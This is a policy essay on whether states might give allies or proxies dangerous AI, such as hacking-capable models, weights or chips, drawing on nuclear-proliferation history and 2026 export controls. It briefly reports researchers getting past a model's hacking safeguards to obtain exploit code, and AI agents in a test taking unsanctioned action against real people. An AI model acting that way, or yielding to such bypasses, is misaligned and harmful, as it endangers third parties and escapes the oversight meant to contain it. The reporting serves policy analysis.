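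Interest explains that change much better. American officials sometimes admitted this in private. According to the Soviet record, Rusk told Gromyko in 1966 that the United States opposed proliferation for its own, even narrow, reasons. Governments probably distinguished allies from terrorists out of both principle and interest, but when the two conflicted over a useful partner, they usually followed interest. Principle and interest hardly ever conflicted over terrorists, so the consistent refusal to give them nuclear weapons is weak evidence of how strong the principle was.

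A proxy can be a state or an armed group. Resolution 1540's ban on support covers only non-state actors, so it doesn't stop a sponsor from helping or overlooking the bomb programme of a weaker state that fights for the sponsor's ends. China helped Pakistan's programme, and the United States overlooked it. An armed group usually counts as a non-state actor under the resolution, whatever its sponsor calls it. In practice, sponsors have treated armed groups as allies when supplying rockets but more like terrorists over nuclear weapons. Sponsors would have less reason to refuse a group a weapon that did less damage, was harder to trace and left the group dependent on them.

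## What would it mean to arm a partner with AI?

A sponsor that would never trust a proxy with a nuclear weapon might still give it AI that can find and exploit software flaws. Governments also worry about AI that can help make biological or chemical weapons, or choose and attack targets in war.

### Which capabilities are dangerous?

The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. In April 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete a year earlier. In three of ten attempts, it also took over an entire simulated company network, a 32-step job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. A newer version of Mythos has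 since completed all of AISI's attack simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the model. *ExploitGym* (2026) instead gave AI agents flaws in real software to turn into working attacks. Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded 120 times, and agents often broke in through a different flaw from the one they had been given. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a review from November, concludes that models still cannot carry out a whole attack on a well-defended target by themselves. That limit matters less to a partner with its own hackers, who could take over where the model gets stuck.

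The evidence on whether AI helps novices in biology is mixed. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as those without it, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. Laboratory work is harder, and Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes an eight-week trial with 153 people who had little experience of it. Only 5.2 percent of those with AI finished the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those with just the internet. The difference is roughly one person, four compared with five, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also used models from mid-2025.

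Both studies tested novices, but a client state that wanted a biological weapon would assign trained biologists to it. How much AI helps experts therefore matters more for selective proliferation. Neither study measured that, and neither tested chemistry.

Armies already use AI in combat. Israel has used software to suggest targets in Gaza, and in Ukraine some drones can keep following a target after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Much of this software is smaller and more specialised than a frontier model, one of the most capable general models of its time. A supplier could therefore improve a partner's targeting without sharing its best AI.

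### Six forms of transfer

The simplest way to share a model is hosted access, in which the partner uses a model that stays on its owner's computers. The owner could instead hand over the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model. The table lists these and other forms of sharing, roughly from easiest to hardest to reverse.

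| Form of transfer | What the recipient can do alone | What the supplier can see or stop | Nearest nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access with safeguards | Use the answers it already has | Can read requests, block some of them and end access | American bombs in NATO countries, under American custody |
| Hosted access with safeguards removed | The same, but the answers may be more dangerous | Can watch and end access, unless it has agreed not to look | Release of those bombs to allied crews in a war |
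| Finished military system | Operate it until it needs parts or updates | Sees little of its use, but can withhold parts and updates | Polaris and Trident missiles for Britain |
| Computing hardware | Run or train any model it can obtain | Sees little of its use, but can refuse further sales and repairs | Enrichment equipment for China |
| Expert advice | Apply it to its own models | Can only stop giving more | Negative guidance for France |
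| Model weights | Run, alter and copy the model | Almost nothing | China's bomb design for Pakistan |

A host can end access almost at once. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreigner use two of its newest models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). By contrast, Moscow took about two months to withdraw its nuclear specialists from China in 1960, and most of an enrichment plant stayed behind.

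But whoever hosts a model cannot take back the answers it has already given. A NATO country that gives up its American bombs has no nuclear weapons left to use, while a partner that loses access to a model may still have a list of flaws the model found in its enemy's networks.

Hosts usually train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters to catch what gets through. They can turn off some of these safeguards for a customer they trust. AISI, for example, tests models with some safety filters disabled. In July 2026, agents in one such test took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations", according to AISI's *Incident Report*. A supplier that removes safeguards therefore has to trust the recipient's competence as well as its intentions.

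NATO planned to release bombs to allied crews only in a war, whereas a host could remove an AI model's safeguards for a single operation and restore them the next day, and few outsiders would know. The partner might not want the host to read its requests, since they could reveal secret operations. If the host agreed not to read them, it would give up much of the control that makes hosted access attractive.

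A finished system, such as a drone with targeting software, works without the supplier's permission, much as Britain's missiles do. The software probably goes out of date faster than a missile because the enemy keeps changing its jamming and camouflage, so the partner soon needs updates. Unlike British missiles, which are kept in submarines, a proxy's drones crash on battlefields where the enemy can collect and study them. Taiwan lost an American Sidewinder missile to China this way in 1958.

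Chips resemble enrichment equipment because they let the partner produce the capability for itself, but the two differ in timing and purpose. The Lanzhou plant took years to produce bomb material, while a partner can run a downloaded model soon after its chips arrive. The same chips can run hospital software or a hacking agent, and a supplier outside the building would struggle to tell which.

Expert advice is harder still to control. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to convey some of the techniques that improve AI systems. Negative guidance to French weapon designers worked in much the same way, but they had to build and explode bombs to test their ideas, while AI developers can often try out a suggestion on their own computers within days. The partner still has to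 build the model, so advice comes before weights in the table.

Weights come last because they give the partner the finished model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* warns that after a public release, users can strip out the safeguards and run copies where nobody can monitor them. A private handover carries the same risk if the partner breaks its promises. Weights are easy to copy, like the Chinese bomb design that turned up in Libya, but a partner can run them on rented computers, whereas a bomb design is useless without fissile material.

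### A worked example

A powerful AI model can fit in a small file. One example is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and most are stored in 4 bits (half a byte) each.

1. **Storage:** 2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes. The actual files come to about 1.56 terabytes because some of the numbers take more space. They fit on a drive that fits in a pocket.
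2. **Sending:** 1.56 terabytes is about 12.5 trillion bits. A connection that carries a billion bits a second would take about three and a half hours.
3. **Running one copy:** The model barely fits on one server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026). SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* prices each chip at $2.26 to $3.00 an hour, so the server would cost about $18 to $24 an hour.
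4. **Running many copies:** In its own tests, the cloud company CoreWeave served up to 32 users at once on 16 similar chips. At that rate, 1,000 users would need about 500 chips, which fill roughly seven racks. The chips would cost $10 million to $13 million a year at SemiAnalysis' prices.

Each of the 1,000 users could be a person or an AI agent that works unattended. The estimate is rough because CoreWeave's test reused a lot of earlier text, which reduces the computing needed.

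Like a model's weights, the 50 kilograms of uranium that China reportedly gave Pakistan were easy to move. As metal they would fill less than three litres, and one aircraft carried them. But guards can detect a theft of uranium by counting and weighing the 50 ingots, whereas a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place. Uranium can also sit in a vault for years, as Pakistan's did, while a model has to be on working computers to be useful. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* describes a study with the research organisation RAND that identified 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights.

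A partner with Kimi K3's weights could give complete copies to ten proxies and still have its own, which it could not do with uranium. Chips would limit how much each of them could do. A small team of hackers could manage with one rented server. The claim in a Lawfare essay that open weights are useless without the infrastructure around them is fair for a country that wants to offer AI to its whole population.

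### Who owns the models, and how long do they last?

The United States could decide who received its bomb designs because it owned them and Congress had made such information secret by law, but private companies own the leading American AI models. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cites a CNBC report from July that Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen who could use their most powerful models until the White House began to intervene. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases.

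The government's legal power to stop a company from publishing weights is also uncertain. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether American law treats weights as speech.

A government that wants to arm a partner with AI may first have to persuade or compel a company to cooperate. A company may also sell a dangerous capability abroad on its own initiative, simply because a customer will pay. Such a sale would be selective proliferation only if the government had deliberately backed it, and outsiders may find it hard to tell whether it had. American officials faced the same difficulty in 1995, when a Chinese firm sold centrifuge parts to Pakistan.

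AI models also go out of date much faster than bombs. AISI measures progress by the length of the cyber tasks that the best models complete 80 percent of the time, where length is how long the task would take a person. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate it would grow about sixfold in a year (2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9), so a partner that received today's best model would be far behind a year later. AISI cautions that the trend is not a forecast, and models released that spring exceeded this trend.

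A supplier could use this to give a partner an old model and keep its own lead, as the Soviet Union did when it sent China missiles its own army had retired. It could also offer hosted access to each new model, and so gain the kind of leverage Kissinger sought over France. But a partner could still do harm with an old model. The model would work poorly against an enemy that uses newer AI to fix its software, but the partner could use it to attack a hospital that never installs updates. The biological information in the model would stay useful for much longer.

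### When anyone can download the model

Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone may download its weights. No nuclear-armed state has published a working bomb design, but AI companies regularly publish models that come close to the best private ones. AISI found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was four to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks. For open models released in 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in October. The two organisations use different tests, so the difference between their estimates does not mean that the gap has widened again.

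If a government shares a new cyber capability only with its allies, they may have it to themselves for about half a year. After that, their enemies and terrorists can download something similar. CAISI, an American government body that tests AI, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards don't stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

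Rationing would work better if companies stopped publishing their best models, because a partner gains little from special access to a model that its enemies can download. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect China to keep releasing basic models freely but to review frontier ones and keep the most sensitive at home. The US government's voluntary review of new frontier models reportedly exempts open-weight ones (Hess 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). Restrictions on publication would not affect copies of Kimi K3 or other models that people have already downloaded.

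## What advanced AI has the United States shared with allies or withheld?

American companies have let some foreign organisations use AI models that are exceptionally good at hacking, but only as hosted services. There is no public evidence that any ally has received the weights of such a model. In spring 2026 the companies mostly chose the foreign users themselves. In June the US government took over part of that decision and barred all foreigners, including those from allied countries, from two of Anthropic's models. It eased the ban after two weeks and lifted it four days later.

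### Who could use Claude Mythos?

Anthropic announced on 7 April that it did not plan to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in a system known for its security, was 27 years old. Anthropic expected other developers to build similar models soon and wanted defenders to fix their software first.

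Anthropic gave access to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. All 11 named partners were American. Participants could use the model through Anthropic or a large cloud company, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use. The project was for defence, but the permitted work included penetration testing, in which a team attacks a system to find its weak points. Flaws that a company finds in its own copy of a widely used program also exist in other users' copies.

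Few foreign governments had access to Anthropic's Mythos model at first. AISI, the British testing institute, tested it in April, and TeckNexus' *Anthropic Mythos Model* describes the institute as the only non-American body with access that spring. The article also cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House opposed Anthropic's proposal to add about 70 organisations on security grounds. The European Union still had no access on 12 May, when Schaefer warned in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (2026) that this could leave Europe more exposed to cyberattacks.

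On 2 June Anthropic went well beyond 70, offering Mythos Preview to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Many of these organisations work in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) justifies the offer on the grounds that, for most of them, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic decided to expand after working with the US government and others for several weeks, so the White House had presumably softened its objection. But each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could start using the model, and some may not have met them when the government stepped in ten days later.

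### The June export controls

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for trusted Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), AISI and the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

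Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the licence requirement for foreign users, which also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. This led Anthropic to shut both models down for everyone. The order did not apply to Anthropic's other models, so foreign partners presumably kept access to the older Mythos Preview.

Lutnick's letter, which Reuters saw, said officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other "countries of concern" could get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. That reason had little to do with allies. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got round Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify some software flaws. In one case it also wrote code that showed how to exploit a flaw.

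Anthropic thought this was a poor reason to withdraw a model. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the report down. But if its tests were right, the order could not have kept this particular ability from China, which already had it.

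Other reports described what had worried officials. Matthew Ferren, a former Defense Department strategist, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* that unauthorised people had reportedly gained access to restricted models. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) adds that Washington thought one Mythos partner, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, was too closely linked to China. These are better reasons to restrict Mythos 5 than the Amazon report, which concerned the version with more safeguards. They would justify dropping one partner or checking the others more carefully, but they do not explain why the British government should lose access.

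A less flattering explanation is that the administration wanted to punish Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. That dispute may have made officials quicker to act, but it can't be the whole explanation, because within two weeks the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of approved partners.

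Lutnick's legal authority was also uncertain. He used a 2018 law on emerging technologies that the Commerce Department had never used in this way, according to an export control expert Reuters consulted. Other experts pointed out that Anthropic does not normally export its models. Customers abroad send requests to its computers, and the export rules do not control remote access. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the decision an unprecedented attempt to use export law to restrict the mere use of a model. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

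The government backed down in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick first let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Semafor counted more than 100 American companies and agencies on the list. For a few days, French engineers at approved American companies could use Mythos 5 while France's cyber agency could not. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

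On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls, and Fable 5 was available again worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

On 30 June, only American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to its international partners. The next day Anthropic announced that access to both models was restored, but it did not say whether that included partners abroad.

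### What the allies complained about

The shutdown began just before a G7 summit in France, where leaders had planned to discuss AI. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, accepted that powerful models might need restrictions but objected that Washington was treating Europe like everybody else. "I would challenge you to find a more trusted partner than Europe," he said. *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes an old European fear that American technology has a "kill switch", and the order showed that hosted AI more or less has one. Ferren relays a report that the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, warned the other leaders about depending on American models.

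The order also fit poorly with Trump's own AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for American AI to become the world standard and for allies to build on it.

Europe still had some access to advanced American AI. By 1 July the European Commission could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, and was still talking to Anthropic about Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Omran Sharaf, an official from the United Arab Emirates (UAE), told Axios that trusted partners should help set the controls instead of having them imposed. Trump showed little sympathy, telling Axios, "The problem we have is that we are leading everybody by a lot," and warning that Europe was losing its way in business.

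NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after the controls ended. The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO's Ankara summit*, drawing on Politico's reporting, describes allies as tired of waiting for Washington to decide who could use the strongest models. They had little chance to complain formally. An official expected the closing statement to mention AI and cyber security only briefly, and a former NATO cyber official said that allies keep subjects they disagree about off the agenda. Senator Jeanne Shaheen planned to attend partly to reassure allies that the United States would not "alienate them" over AI.

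### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

While the export controls came and went, the government was designing a more permanent system. Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing. The text, published as Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a process with three parts:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability.
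2. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose together which trusted partners get early access, in order to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure.

The order describes the process as voluntary and says it should not be read as authorizing compulsory licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in late June that the order had created compulsory licensing anyway, and cited the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. That overstates what the order did, since Lutnick had used a separate law, but it fairly describes how companies now had to behave. After the Commerce Department forced one company's model offline in a single evening, other developers had a strong reason to take part in the voluntary process.

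By July the White House was also dictating which companies and other organizations could use new models, according to a CNBC report reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*. The White House had just launched a clearinghouse with industry to deal with software flaws, as the order required.

Officials finished the detailed framework at the start of August and decided not to publish it. It was not classified, but a White House official did not think that obliged them to share it widely, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework applies to closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. The framework limits who can use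 a model during the 30-day review and requires secure storage and detailed access logs during that period.

Nobody outside the process seems to know whether an allied government can be a trusted partner. When Axios asked in August, the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not reply (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* on 10 September. On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as an open question whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

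The answer matters most for AISI, which had tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch. If the framework gives American officials exclusive access for the first 30 days, AISI would have to wait. If developers need American approval to share a model abroad, AISI could lose early access. The executive order settles neither point. It puts the US government ahead of "other trusted partners", but it does not forbid developers from letting a foreign government test the model in the meantime, and it does not mention foreign governments.

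The United States has no published standard that an ally must meet to get early access to a covered frontier model. It did have one for sharing nuclear weapon designs, because Congress published a test in 1958 that required an ally to have made "substantial progress."

### Chips as a second channel

The United States also decides which countries can buy advanced American chips. In July 2026 it moved the UAE into its most trusted group of countries for exports, which should make it easier for the UAE to buy chips.

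The United States has restricted other partners' access to advanced chips. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, exporters need a licence to send them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the stated reason as diversion, the risk that the chips might end up serving China. The rule exempts buyers headquartered in the United States, so an American cloud company can still equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence if the exporter reports the sale. Formal alliances clearly did not determine how the United States treated each partner, since Thailand is a treaty ally and the UAE is not.

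The same rule covers data centres anywhere in the world that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China. The Commerce Department's announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), unusually describes the rule's text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

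The rule also abolished the export category for AI model weights. President Joe Biden's administration had created that category in January 2025 as part of a wider rule, and Trump's officials announced in May 2025 that they would not enforce the wider rule. The government thus removed its one standing control on weights a few months after claiming power over people who only send requests to a model. Lutnick could presumably still write to a single company, as he did in June, if it tried to hand weights to a foreign government.

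### What foreign users got

| Decision | Who made it | Stated reason | Effect on foreign users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing launch, 7 April | Anthropic | Fix software before others have similar models | Very little, apart from testing by AISI |
| Glasswing expansion, 2 June | Anthropic, after working with the US government | Attacks on these organisations could harm huge numbers of people | Hosted access for defence in over 15 countries |
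| Ban on foreign nationals, 12 June | Lutnick | Possible use by Chinese or Russian military intelligence | Lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Approved list, 26 June | Lutnick | Safeguards now appropriate | Mythos 5 for foreign staff of approved American organisations |
| End of controls, 30 June | Commerce Department | Fable now in line with American interests | Fable 5 for the public; Mythos 5 uncertain |
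| Chip rule, 19 November | Treasury and National Security Council, through the Commerce Department | Diversion to China | Licences for chips in five more countries |

None of these decisions gave a foreign government permission to use a model for attack, an option the United States kept for itself. American agencies, including the NSA, had been testing Mythos for digital espionage as well as defence, according to The Next Web. On 5 June Trump directed officials in a memorandum to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

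Restricting the model to defensive use depends on monitoring, because an attacker could use it in much the same way. Anthropic keeps Mythos customers' data for 30 days by default so it can look for misuse. But it would have trouble detecting a partner that scanned its own software for legitimate reasons and then passed the results to its country's intelligence service.

The government acted more as a gatekeeper than a supplier. Anthropic owned the models and proposed most of the foreign users, while officials approved, opposed or ended their access. The Glasswing expansion comes closest to selective proliferation because the government was involved and the recipients got something dangerous, but its main purpose was to fix software.

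### Should allies get more?

Ferren argues that allies should get access soon. He cites estimates that China's best models are three to eight months behind America's, so defenders have only that long to fix their software before a hostile state has something like Mythos. He thinks wide access is worth it even if some attackers get access too, and that allies will not build on American AI if Washington can withdraw it without warning. More than 80 cyber security executives and experts signed an open letter against the June controls within two days. In August, five Democratic senators wrote that unpredictable limits could push foreign governments and businesses towards Chinese models, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

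By June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws, and Anthropic reported that the bottleneck was now checking and repairing them. This weakens the case for speed, because more users would add to the backlog. But much of an ally's critical software is its own. An American bank will not scan the control system of an Estonian power station, so someone in Estonia needs access to do it.

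The best argument for restriction is that every new partner gives attackers another way to reach the model. Someone who steals one partner's login can use the model until somebody notices, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a technique that defeats most of its safeguards at once. Misuse could harm the United States too. The Next Web reports that, in a government test, Mythos found flaws in classified American systems within hours.

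This is a good argument for vetting partners and being able to cut one off quickly, but it doesn't justify the June order, which applied the same rule to Britain and Russia. Ferren, who wants tighter limits on China's access to chips, objects mainly to decisions made without warning or explanation, and he seems clearly right about that.

### Where matters stood in early December 2026

By then Anthropic had replaced Glasswing's single list with something more like a permanent licensing system. On 6 October it opened an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three levels of access, and moved existing Glasswing members into one called Specialized Access. Security teams can apply to use Anthropic's strongest models with fewer of the filters that block hacking requests. Those models now include Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic also offers to approved life scientists, according to Anthropic's *Claude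 Mythos 5.2*. It costs $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input, compared with $25 for Mythos Preview, so price is now less of an obstacle for a small country's cyber agency.

Anthropic's description of Mythos 5.2 mentions vetting but does not list eligible countries. The Commerce Department lifted the June controls but kept the power to withdraw access again. An allied agency can apply to Anthropic, but there is no published rule on whether the US government would object.

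## What advanced AI have China and Russia given their partners?

There is no public evidence that China or Russia has secretly given a powerful AI model to another government or an armed group, or that either country gives its partners special hosted access, as Anthropic does for approved foreign users of Mythos. Chinese companies have published strong models that anyone can use. American officials say that Iran got satellite images from Chinese companies, and drones and targeting information from Russia, for its 2026 war with the United States and Israel.

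### Satellite images for Iran and the Houthis

On 8 May 2026 the United States sanctioned three Chinese companies over satellite images of its forces. The US State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2026) accuses MizarVision of publishing open-source images of American military activity, and The Earth Eye of providing images to Iran. It accuses Chang Guang, a commercial satellite company, of photographing American and allied bases to meet Iranian requests, and of supplying images to the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen, for targeting American forces.

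Only the MizarVision case clearly involves AI. The company uses AI software to identify aircraft, ships and missile defences in Western and Chinese data. *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* (2026), a Washington Post investigation carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that shortly before the war the company published the number and types of aircraft at bases in Israel, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. The software saves analysts a great deal of searching, but the company relies on others for the images.

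American officials disagree about how useful this was to Iran. Army Recognition reports that officials at the US Defense Intelligence Agency think Iran's Revolutionary Guard used MizarVision's labelled images to plan missile and drone strikes. Other officials doubt that such companies pose a real threat. Jing'an Technology, a competitor, posted what it said was a recording of two American stealth bombers talking to each other, then deleted it. These companies have a reason to exaggerate because they want customers.

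The most serious accusation concerns an Iranian missile attack on 17 July that killed three American soldiers at an air base in Jordan. American officials told the Wall Street Journal that Iran had obtained high-resolution images from Chinese sources before and after the attack, according to Ynet's *Iran obtained Chinese satellite images before deadly strike on US troops* (2026). They did not name the suppliers or accuse the Chinese government of direct involvement. Iran also had Russian images and its own satellites and spies, so outsiders cannot tell how much the Chinese images contributed. Beijing rejected the accusation and demanded evidence. Hindustan Times' *Chinese satellite intel helped Iran target US bases, track Hormuz ships* (2026) describes a similar report that Chinese data had helped Iran track ships in the Strait of Hormuz.

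It is unclear whether the Chinese government was behind any of this. MizarVision is partly state-owned, according to Army Recognition. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told the Post that Beijing can disclaim responsibility for ostensibly private companies even when they act at its direction. But the companies may also have acted for profit, as the firm that sold Pakistan ring magnets in 1995 may have done. The July attack came after months of American warnings to Beijing, which suggests that the Chinese government at least tolerated the trade.

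Chang Guang responded by posting detailed pictures of the Nvidia and Apple headquarters in California. A spokesman called them "routine satellite news" and said the company's images were publicly available (Zhang, 2026, *Chinese satellite company releases images of Nvidia, Apple HQs*). Public availability does not answer the charge that Chang Guang took pictures at Iran's request, which would have given Iran a say in what the satellites photographed. It would be a fair defence if the company had only published pictures.

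Pakistan may have had similar help. In July 2025 Rahul Singh, one of India's deputy army chiefs, said China had given Pakistan live information about Indian forces during the brief conflict between India and Pakistan that May. Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, denied that his country had outside support. Even if Singh was right, he was describing shared intelligence, not the transfer of an AI system.

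China's ordinary exports contain more AI than any of this. Uganda's police said in 2019 that they had bought a $126 million camera network with facial recognition from the Chinese company Huawei. Such systems can help a government repress its own people, but they pose little threat to other countries. China also offers developing countries help with civilian AI, and sponsored a UN resolution on the subject in 2024. These offers are closer to Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace than to Khrushchev's promise of a sample bomb.

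### Chinese models that anyone can download

Open-weight models are the only powerful AI that has clearly gone from China to its partners. Hackers in both Pakistan and India can download GLM-5.3, which can turn security fixes into working attacks. China gave Pakistan a bomb design partly to constrain India, but a model available to both countries does much less to shift the balance of power between them.

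Publication may still help some countries more than others. An American agency that can use Mythos gains little from GLM-5.3, while an Iranian one that cannot get Mythos may gain a lot. Chinese companies may in effect be arming America's enemies, though nothing suggests that they publish models for this purpose. They have a commercial reason to publish, since low prices and improving quality have won them users around the world.

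The Houthis can download the same models. To favour a partner, China would have to offer something that others can't download, such as a newer model, a version trained for hacking, or engineers to set up the system. There is no public evidence that it has done so.

### Beijing's proposed export controls

In 2026 Beijing began to consider sharing less of its AI abroad. By July officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) reports that the list also covers chip design and large computing clusters.

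China has proposed banning exports of technology for generating malicious code and restricting exports of technology for finding software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The ministry said one aim was to prevent the misuse of AI that can write and modify malicious software by itself.

Beijing's proposal would let foreigners keep using Chinese models through websites and apps but would control deployment of those models on computers abroad, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains. The American order of June, by contrast, stopped foreigners from using two models on Anthropic's own computers. It is sensible for a supplier to control copies more strictly than hosted access, because it cannot recall a copy.

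But the exemptions are large. The controls would not apply to technology that is already public, so anyone could keep using GLM-5.3, and companies could export open-source technology under simplified licensing. On 22 October a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to publish models and license them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Beijing evidently does not intend to stop all publication of models.

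The ministry took public comments until 15 November. If it adopts the controls, licensing could make selective supply easier, because officials could approve a transfer to Pakistan and refuse the same one to India. The proposed ban on malicious-code technology appears to cover friendly countries too, but a rule for exporters might not stop the Chinese military from sharing its own tools.

### Russian drones and intelligence for Iran

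The drone trade between Iran and Russia began with Iran as the supplier. Iran developed the Shahed, a cheap drone that flies into its target and explodes, and the Houthis first used it against Saudi Arabia in 2019. In 2022, Russia agreed to pay about $1.75 billion to produce it. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes how Russian factories then improved the drone, which Russia calls the Geran, with radio links, cameras, jet engines and better protection against jamming. Many of the new parts were Chinese.

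In March 2026 American and European officials said that Russia was sending improved drones back to Iran. According to AP's *Russia is sending upgraded drones used in the Ukraine war to Iran*, an American defence official thought they might include a version that uses AI to keep flying without a signal, but did not know which version Russia was sending. A European official could not confirm the transfer and thought it might be largely symbolic. Antonio Giustozzi, a researcher quoted in RUSI's *Russia sending drones to Iran, western intelligence says* (2026), said the Iranians needed better drones rather than more of them.

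Iran was apparently still seeking better drones in September. Ynet's *Iran seeks Russia’s jet-powered upgrade of its Shahed drones* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Iran had asked Russia for advanced Gerans, including jet-powered models that fly at up to 600 kilometres an hour. Iran would have had less reason to ask if it had received many of them in the spring.

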